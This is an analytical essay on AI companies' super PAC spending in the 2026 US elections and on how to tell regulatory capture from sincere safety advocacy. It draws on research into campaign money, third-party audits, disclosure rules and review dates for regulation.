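Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November, and the AI groups did badly in close races. The table shows some of the races they spent on. The results and most of the amounts come from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, and the South Carolina amount comes from the later Citation Needed tracker. Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group, and Guardrails Alliance describes itself as workers and activists who want stronger AI rules.

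| Race | AI group and spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future, $5.2 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, about $1 million for Mike Rogers (Republican) | Rogers lost |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 for Susan Collins (Republican) | Collins lost |
| Alabama District 2 | Public First, $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in the primary | Marques lost in November |
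| North Carolina District 1 | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in the primary; Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 against her in the general election | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado District 8 | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First, $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) in the primary | Ricketts won |

Graham's was the only competitive general-election race on which Leading the Future spent heavily. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". On election day, voters elsewhere rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. About half the money for Graham came from Building the Future, a super PAC that Leading the Future's backers set up to support candidates who favour data centres. It began advertising in mid-October. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) shows that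 it had reported no donations up to the end of September, so South Carolinians probably had to vote before they could look up its donors.

A national swing against Republicans, rather than AI money, explains much of Graham's defeat, since Democrats also won Senate seats in Texas and Kansas, where White lists little or no AI money. Most of the AI groups' losing candidates were Republicans, including some that Public First supported. A network that supports many Republicans will have a poor record after a good year for Democrats, whatever effect its advertisements had.

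### How a threat can work without a win

Kovacevich says the networks' strategies are partly about "sending a signal to other politicians". Leading the Future warns that it will attack legislators who push for AI regulation without the industry's input, while Public First promises to support them.

A threat like this can be cheap, because the super PAC has to carry it out only when someone ignores it. Suppose 20 legislators are each thinking of sponsoring a strict AI bill, and a super PAC can afford to attack three of them. An attack would reduce a legislator's chance of re-election by 10 percentage points. If only one legislator sponsors a bill, the super PAC will attack that legislator, who loses the full 10 points. If all 20 do, each has a 15 percent chance of being attacked and loses 1.5 points on average. The threat is therefore strongest against a legislator who acts alone, as those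 who propose a new kind of bill often do.

If the threat works, the 20 legislators never introduce their bills, and the super PAC keeps its money. The $34 million that Leading the Future held in October could therefore have influenced legislators without being spent. This makes deterrence hard to measure, because nobody records the bills that legislators were afraid to introduce.

But the threat of an attack works only if legislators believe it would hurt them. Fairshake and other crypto groups spent $64 million to keep Brown from returning to the Senate in 2026, but he won. White argues that his win greatly weakens the industry's influence, which depends on fear. In Utah, the Republican state legislator Doug Fiefia resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, criticised AI super PACs in his campaign, and won his race for the state Senate.

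The threat probably still works better in primaries. Turnout is low, the candidates belong to the same party, and voters may know little about them, so advertising can make more difference. About $31 million of the $48.5 million that crypto super PACs spent on competitive primaries and runoffs supported the winning side, a much better record than they had in close races in November. A legislator in a safe seat may have much more to fear from $8 million spent against them in a primary than from the other party.

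### Why rival companies pay for opposite sides

The main AI donors disagree about which laws they want, although companies in the same industry often want the same ones. White told Michigan Public that the fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic", as well as their different approaches to safety. OpenAI's part is indirect, since the money came from its president and from investors.

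The networks disagree less than their advertising suggests. Josh Vlasto, who helps run Leading the Future, says the group wants a consistent national framework and denies that it opposes all state laws. Carson accepts that preemption would be natural if Congress passed comprehensive federal rules. Both groups want some protection for children online. They mainly disagree about how strict the federal law must be before it replaces state laws.

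Even a small disagreement can lead to a lot of spending if the law is valuable enough. Suppose each side would gain $500 million if Congress adopted its version of a federal law instead of the other side's. If spending $20 million raises a side's chance of getting its version by 5 percentage points, the expected gain is $25 million, so the spending is worthwhile. But if the other side does the same, the chances go back to where they were and both have lost $20 million, though neither can safely stop unless the other does too.

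Kovacevich thinks that Andreessen Horowitz and the Brockmans created Leading the Future in response to Anthropic's support for AI laws, and Public First then started in response to Leading the Future. The politicians who receive the money may not be in a hurry to settle the dispute. Under Fred McChesney's theory of rent extraction, politicians can profit from keeping a threat to an industry alive. When both sides are rich, politicians can collect from people who fear the law and from people who want it.

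Both sides say they are acting in the public interest. Vlasto argues that Congress needs to act urgently because people are adopting AI quickly. In February, Anthropic (2026) said the policies it supports are not for its own benefit, since they would mean "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". It also denied trying to hold back smaller developers and said transparency rules should apply only to companies that develop the most powerful models.

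Anthropic's defence is fairly convincing for transparency rules, which cost a large developer little and mostly exempt small ones. It is less convincing for the tighter export controls on AI chips that Anthropic also wants Public First Action to support. A serious security argument supports these controls, but they would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Leading the Future's defence depends on what it would accept in a federal law. If that law protected people less than the state laws it replaced, the campaign for it would be attempted corrosive capture.

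### Does political money change policy?

The Campaign Legal Center counts more than $180 million in donations from AI donors to super PACs and nonprofits before the election. It argues that corporations "tend to get the policies they bought and paid for" while the public's concerns go unheard, though academic research gives a more complicated picture.

In *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder reviewed about 40 studies of contributions and votes in Congress. In about three-quarters of the cases, contributions had no statistically significant effect or seemed to have the opposite effect to the one expected. Legislators' parties, beliefs and voters explained their votes much better than contributions did. In *Quid Pro Quo?* (2020), Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch studied companies that had given money to candidates in very close elections.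 If contributions bought valuable favours, a company's share price should have risen when its candidate narrowly won, but they found no significant gain.

Money seems better at buying access. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Kalla and Broockman report an experiment with a political group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. They randomly chose which offices learned that the people coming were donors. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend if their office knew this. A meeting doesn't guarantee a vote, but it may be enough for a company that mainly wants to change a definition on page 80 of a bill.

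In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Kalla and Broockman combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising have an average effect of zero on whom people vote for in general elections. They found more persuasion in primaries, where voters can't just vote for their usual party. These findings support the networks' decision to spend most of their money on primaries, and make it less surprising that spending $64 million failed to beat Brown.

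Most of this research concerns contributions that the law limits to a few thousand dollars, so it may not apply well to a super PAC that can spend $8 million on one race. Studies of votes also miss bills that legislators never introduced. And the spending can be worthwhile even if its effect is too small for researchers to detect. If a strict law would cost Leading the Future's donors $10 billion, the network's $37.6 million in spending would pay for itself by making the law 0.4 percentage points less likely.

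### When the money becomes the issue

Backlash can cancel the benefit of advertising. Suppose a super PAC's advertisements win a candidate 2 percent of voters, but 20 percent of voters find out who paid for them, and a tenth of those turn against the candidate. The candidate loses 2 percent of voters and ends up no better off.

According to Bot Mutiny's summary, The Intercept cites a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. About three-quarters of them said they would be less likely to support a candidate who had help from an AI super PAC. Guardrails Alliance, which wants stricter AI rules, paid for the poll. Respondents may also well vote for their usual party anyway. Rogelberg cites another survey, in which AI ranked 29th among 39 issues in importance to voters. The backlash is probably real but smaller than the first poll suggests.

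Advertisements that don't mention AI are less likely to cause a backlash, but they also make a victory less useful to the donors. A Republican who wins as a "MAGA warrior" can't claim that voters chose a national AI framework. The donors get at most a grateful legislator, who may stop supporting them once the same voters complain about a data centre.

In October Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and an ally of the donors, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future ended the election with just over $20 million in the bank, enough for two more campaigns like the one against Bores.

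The backlash also gives donors a reason to stay hidden. A super PAC must put its own name on its advertisements, but voters can learn almost nothing about who funds it from a name like Think Big or Jobs and Democracy. California requires many political advertisements to list their biggest donors, and Congress could adopt a similar rule for federal elections that also covered money passed through nonprofits. Some people who give to unpopular causes would lose their privacy, so the rule should apply only to large gifts. A threshold of $100,000 would protect nearly every ordinary donor while covering the people who paid for most of these campaigns.

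## How can one tell capture from sincere concern about safety?

Even complete records of who paid for the AI campaigns of 2026 would not show whether the donors feared AI, their competitors, or both. Since 2023, people have often tried to settle disagreements about AI rules by accusing each other of regulatory capture.

### The accusations and the answers

In his June 2023 essay, Marc Andreessen cast the chief executives who wanted licences as bootleggers and claimed that bootleggers usually win. He gave the example of banking reform after the 2008 financial crisis. Reformers wanted to end the danger from banks that were "too big to fail", but Andreessen wrote that the big banks took over the reform and came out of it bigger. He added that people who are paid to warn about AI are probably bootleggers too.

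That last step makes the theory very hard to disprove, because few people can study a danger full-time without a salary. It would also count against Andreessen, whose firm makes money from AI start-ups.

In October 2023 Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain and now invests in AI start-ups, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some big technology companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. At about the same time Yann LeCun, then at Meta, accused the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind of attempting regulatory capture. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis said he mostly disagreed with LeCun. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, replied to Ng that he had himself left Google to speak freely about the danger.

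Hinton's answer is a good rebuttal to the claim that big companies invented the fear. But it doesn't explain why the companies repeat it, since a company can profit from a true warning.

Two years later David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that hurting start-ups would make no sense because they were among its most important customers. He added that California's SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, spared companies with revenue below $500 million.

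Amodei was right about SB 53's effect on start-ups, and Sacks overstated Anthropic's influence on state regulation, since R Street counts more than 1,500 AI bills in state legislatures within a year. But Amodei's point about start-ups does not justify the chip export controls that Anthropic also wants.

### When "capture" becomes a slogan

All four accusers had something to gain from lighter rules. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of companies whose accusations of capture "seem to serve their own interests". Their examples include statements by Andreessen, his firm and LeCun. Some writers call it reverse regulatory capture when an industry complains of capture to avoid regulation.

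Ride-hailing companies benefited from the same kind of argument. Laura Adler's 2021 study of Boston, which Wei and colleagues cite, found that talk of regulatory capture helped legitimise the deregulation of the city's ride-for-hire industry. The complaint had a lot of truth in it, because a fixed number of taxi permits did protect their owners. That was a reason to issue more permits, but it had no bearing on whether drivers should have background checks.

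Anyone who distrusts Anthropic's support for a rule because Anthropic might profit should distrust Andreessen's opposition for the same reason. After discounting both, one can judge only the rule itself.

### Safety techniques as a way around rules

A company can also use its safety work to avoid regulation. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) describes two ways of doing this. The company can use a safety technique to take an activity outside the scope of an existing law, or to persuade lawmakers to write a milder one.

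Their examples of the first mostly concern privacy. In 2018 Google and Mastercard used encryption to match online advertisements with purchases in shops, without either company seeing the other's customer records. This gave customers some privacy, and it also let the companies argue that privacy law didn't apply because they were not sharing personal data. In 2021 Google told the EU that such techniques would make it difficult to give regulators the direct access to datasets that the draft AI Act required.

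Tests of dangerous abilities can serve the second purpose. In 2023 OpenAI called them "nascent" and urged the American government to help them mature. Amodei made a similar point about California's SB 1047 in 2024, calling the newness of the science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge argue that this directs attention to voluntary standards, with the companies as the technical authorities. The AI Now Institute likewise complains in *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* that most safety efforts have been voluntary and led by industry.

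Amodei had a point, since a law that required a particular test in 2024 might have required a bad one. But the science of testing AI will be unfinished for as long as AI keeps changing, so a company could make the same argument every year. A legislature can avoid the problem by requiring developers to test their models and publish the results, and by letting a regulator choose and update the tests.

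Some people who ask for more evidence are not stalling. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticises the demand for strong evidence before regulation, but warns against treating everyone who makes it as one camp. Yew and Judge are similarly careful not to claim that the techniques fail to protect people, and encryption clearly can protect them. A technique can protect customers and also help a company avoid a law, so proof that it helps the company doesn't show that it fails to protect customers.

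### What researchers have found

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. None of the experts worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of those were doubtful. One said that AI companies had not yet made their products commercially successful, so they had no market to defend. The other said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars.

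Most interviewees did not think industry had already captured American AI policy. They also named 14 goals for regulation, and only preventing harm came up in nearly every interview. This makes capture hard to identify, because people who disagree about the public interest will disagree about which policies go against it.

These results are a useful record of expert opinion in early 2024, but the sample was small and not random. The interviews also came before the veto of SB 1047, the campaign for federal preemption and the AI super PACs. The first doubter's reason no longer holds, because OpenAI and Anthropic now have valuable businesses to defend.

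In *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), Thomas Metcalf worries more about rules that help the powerful. According to the Longterm Wiki, Metcalf argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture, describes the injustices that could follow, and finds the existing proposals for preventing them inadequate. This doesn't contradict the interviews, because Metcalf describes what safety rules could be used for, while the interviewees mostly described what companies were trying to get. Metcalf's warning applies much more to a licensing requirement than to California's reporting duties.

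R Street applies Yandle's theory to AI and accepts that many safety advocates, its "Baptists", are sincere. It thinks strong competition among AI developers gives them a motive to seek rules that favour incumbents. It proposes private governance, in which companies that certify or insure AI compete for customers' trust. Credit-rating agencies are one of its examples, but they are a poor model because, before 2008, the leading agencies gave top ratings to risky mortgage investments while being paid by the issuers.

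Birhane and colleagues counted 249 instances of capture in 100 news articles, but the count needs to be treated with caution. They picked 25 of the articles from a collection about capture and sampled the other 75 from Reuters. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the first group but only 3 percent of the second, so the choice of articles strongly affected the results. Two people read each article, and at first they chose exactly the same labels for only 21 of the 100. They then discussed their disagreements and dropped the labels they could not agree on.

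Their 27 categories also include "ethics washing", "playing victim" and disregard for existing laws. But a company that breaks copyright law hasn't captured a regulator unless it also influences policy. The study is more useful as a catalogue of tactics than as a measure of capture, which it was not meant to be.

American agencies usually have to invite public comments on a proposed rule, and companies might use this to overwhelm officials with technical material. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026) tested this possibility directly by counting the sources cited in each of 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI.

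Businesses cited fewer sources than most other commenters did. In comments of the same length, civil society groups included 2.3 times as many citations as businesses, and universities included 2.4 times as many. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. All kinds of organisations commonly cited their own work, but 38 of the 779 commenters made more than half of these self-citations.

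Tran and colleagues conclude there is little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry capture regulators through information. They also think these results conflict with the industry's own calls for evidence-based policy. Both conclusions are reasonable, but a citation count misses information that a company gives without citing anything, such as its own test results. Businesses may not bother with citations if they can explain their position to officials in a meeting. The study also couldn't measure whether the comments changed any rules.

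### Why support for a rule reveals so little

A frightened company and a greedy one may support the same law. How much their support reveals depends on how differently the two would behave. If an observer begins by thinking that a company is equally likely to be sincere or to care only about profit, then after it supports a law

chance that it is sincere = s / (s + p)

where s is the chance that a sincere company would support the law and p is the chance that a profit-seeking one would. For a cheap reporting law, s might be 90 percent and p 60 percent, because the law could head off something stricter. The company's support then raises the chance that it is sincere only from 50 to 60 percent. If p were 10 percent, the same support would raise it to 90 percent.

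Even a strict rule can appeal to a company that cares only about money. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a developer that makes a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it. A suitable safety standard for the two firms can improve both safety and performance, because each firm can rely on the other to do its part. A selfish developer might therefore ask for the same standard as a sincere one. In the same model, a weak standard for the specialist alone can make the product less safe, so a sincere company could do harm by supporting one.

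People within companies also disagree with one another. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said that industry often supports people who already share its views, so it doesn't have to pay anyone to change their mind. A researcher who testifies may therefore be completely sincere even when the company that paid for the trip is not.

The usual two-part test for capture avoids this problem because it depends only on the outcome and the industry's influence, not on motive. But motive still matters for Carpenter and Moss's stricter test, which requires that the industry knowingly acted against the public interest. Knowing a company's motive also helps to predict whether it will defend a rule after the political pressure has gone, and to judge how far to trust claims about its models that nobody else can check.

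### Did the company hold the view before it had money at stake?

People can't have adopted a belief to protect a business that didn't exist yet. Jack Clark, whose essay provoked Sacks, argued for AI regulation while working at OpenAI, a year before he co-founded Anthropic. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, Clark and Hadfield (2020) proposed that governments make AI developers buy oversight from private regulators, which would compete with each other under government supervision. They also complained that most existing efforts were self-regulation.

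This is fairly good evidence that Clark's support for regulation is sincere, though OpenAI already had a commercial arm and a large investment from Microsoft. It also gives a more innocent explanation for a weakness in Anthropic's 2026 draft bill, which let developers choose and pay their evaluators. The draft resembles an idea Clark published six years earlier. The weakness is just as serious even if the people who wrote the bill meant well.

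LeCun also passes the test, because he argued in 2019, years before Meta released its Llama models, that people had no reason to fear AI would try to dominate them. Sincere people evidently disagree about AI, so passing the test can clear someone of opportunism but can't show that they are right.

### Does the rule cost the company more than its rivals?

A company can profit from an expensive rule that costs its rivals more, so its cost relative to theirs is better evidence of sincerity than its cost alone.

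Anthropic's support for SB 53 does well on this measure because the law mostly spares small developers. That is good evidence against Sacks's charge that Anthropic wanted to crush start-ups. But the law's duties are so light for a company of Anthropic's size that supporting them is weak evidence that it would accept a real sacrifice for safety.

In his reply to Sacks, Amodei said Anthropic had stopped selling to companies under Chinese control, which cost it significant revenue. The policy applied only to Anthropic, so its rivals were free to take those customers. But it also fits Anthropic's campaign against Chinese competitors, so the motive could still be mixed.

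### Does the company ask for the same thing in private?

Wei and colleagues report that many companies support AI regulation much more in public than in private. The best-known example is OpenAI's 2022 paper for EU officials, but it concerned a much weaker model than the ones OpenAI later publicly proposed licences for.

A fairer comparison would use one company's public and private positions on the same subject at the same time. Anthropic's leaked bill comes closer to that, because the company was publicly promoting its Advanced AI Framework while showing congressional offices a draft that it said left out some things it wanted in law.

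Outsiders usually see a company's private lobbying requests only if someone leaks them, and people leak the embarrassing ones. When a company's private letters match its speeches, nobody publishes the letters, so the company gets no credit for being consistent.

### Whom would the exemptions help?

A company that says small firms can't afford to comply with a rule should be content with an exemption for small firms. If it instead asks for an exemption based on a feature of its own product, that exemption will still apply when the company is large.

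Cédric O was France's minister for digital affairs and a known critic of the technology industry before he became a shareholder in and adviser to Mistral, a French AI developer. He then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company. O may have sincerely wanted a European competitor to the American companies, but his change of job makes his lobbying look worse, and the exemption would not have made Mistral's models safer.

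Requests to exempt open-source models are harder to judge. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, asked for such exemptions throughout SB 1047. Open models help competition and research, but Yew and Judge point out that nobody has settled what "open source" means for AI. A company can therefore call its model open and claim the exemption without publishing much about how it made the model. A legislature could address this by listing what a developer must publish to qualify, but it would still have to decide whether a dangerous open model should qualify.

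### Will the company let someone else enforce the rule?

A company risks little by making a promise if it also decides whether it has kept that promise. The accord that six AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 was voluntary, so signing it was almost no evidence that they were sincere.

A better test will come if the administration tries to make the accord binding. A company that supports penalties and outside inspectors for the promises it has already made gives up something valuable. A company that objects may have a decent reason, such as a badly drafted penalty, but it should be able to propose a better penalty.

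Voluntary promises can start sooner than a law, and Wei and colleagues accept that self-regulation is often beneficial. But they worry that companies use such promises to set the agenda, so that lawmakers begin with what the industry already does.

### Auditors who don't depend on the company

Legislators can't wait to establish every company's motives, so they need safeguards that work whatever those motives are. The best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay their own auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe an experiment they ran with the state regulator. They assigned auditors at random to some of the factories, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory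 met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less.

This supports assigning evaluators to AI developers instead of letting developers choose them. Assigning them would also reduce the risk of entry-barrier capture, because an incumbent couldn't use a friendly evaluator to pass a test that newcomers fail. But AI evaluations are harder to repeat than measurements of a chimney's emissions, which anyone with the right instrument can recheck. The government would need experts who could tell a careful evaluation from a poor one.

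### Experts who don't work for the industry

Officials who know little about AI have to rely on companies to explain it. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend more technical staff in government, better salaries, and non-industry funding for outside researchers. Fifty specialists at $500,000 each would cost $25 million a year, less than Anthropic spends on computing in six hours.

There is little direct evidence that this prevents capture. One expert interviewed, who had worked in Congress, said that technical staff sometimes make the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. Whether that is good depends on whether those rules are necessary. Companies have also helped to pay for technical advisers in Congress, which makes the advisers much less useful as a safeguard against capture. Strict limits on moving between government and industry would reduce divided loyalties but make it harder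 to hire people who know how the models work.

An agency's other duties also matter. The American agency that oversaw offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon disaster also collected the government's income from oil. The Obama administration abolished it and divided its work among three new bodies, which separated safety inspection from revenue collection. Anthropic's draft bill would have had evaluators register with the Commerce Department, whose job includes promoting American business. A separate safety office would avoid that conflict, though it would take longer to set up.

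### Disclosure, and help for people who can't afford lobbyists

Disclosure makes influence easier to see. Because senior European Commission officials register their meetings, researchers could calculate that 77 percent of their meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry. Congress could make American lobbying reports more useful by requiring companies to state their position on each bill and publish any draft text they give to legislators. This rule would have made Anthropic's bill public from the start. Companies might respond by making more requests in conversation, so the rule should cover meetings too.

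Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency would be enough. One thought a register of meetings would help slightly. People have to read the records and have some way to act on them, and a company can more easily afford to pay someone to do that than a patients' group can.

Some governments therefore pay for an advocate to represent the public. Many American states have an office that argues for consumers when electricity companies ask to raise their prices. Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller found in 2014 that regulators allowed the companies lower returns in states with such an office. Daniel Schwarcz's case studies of American insurance regulation also give some support for using publicly backed consumer representatives. These findings are encouraging, but electricity prices are easier to argue about than the chance of an AI disaster, and lower returns can lead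 companies to invest too little.

An AI advocate would need to get involved early. The comments that Tran and colleagues studied suggest that universities and civil society groups already supply plenty of evidence once an agency asks for it. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought the most important stage came before anyone had drafted a proposal, when industry has the most access. A funded advocate could attend meetings at that stage, although adding people would slow the process down.

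Public-interest groups and their donors can also have interests of their own. An advocate who receives public money should have to name any other funders. Birhane and colleagues recommend similar protections drawn from the campaigns against tobacco, such as binding rules for contact between officials and industry, but admit that efforts to restrain tobacco, drug and oil companies have often fallen short.

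### A date for looking again

A rule that made sense when a legislature passed it may become a barrier to newcomers or miss the most dangerous models, as California's compute threshold now risks doing. Dickinson argues that laws written for one technology go out of date and that agencies find them hard to update, so courts should mostly apply general law instead. Lawsuits can adapt to new technology, but they come after the damage is done, and AI companies have been asking legislatures to limit them.

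Regular reviews would deal with part of Dickinson's objection. In the 1970s many American states went further and passed sunset laws, under which an agency would close unless the legislature renewed it. Several states later dropped or suspended these laws, partly because the reviews took a lot of work and led to few closures. An expiry date also helps an industry that wants no rule, since it only has to block the renewal. And politicians could use each deadline to collect money from both sides, as McCaffery thinks they did with the American estate tax.

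A review date without an expiry date avoids most of this. An independent body could check every year whether a threshold still covers the most dangerous models and whether small firms are struggling to comply, then publish its advice. The old rule would stay in force until the legislature or regulator changed it, so a company that wanted a weaker rule would gain nothing by delaying the review. If the law also set a deadline for responding to the advice, a company using an outdated rule to keep competitors out would gain nothing from delay either.
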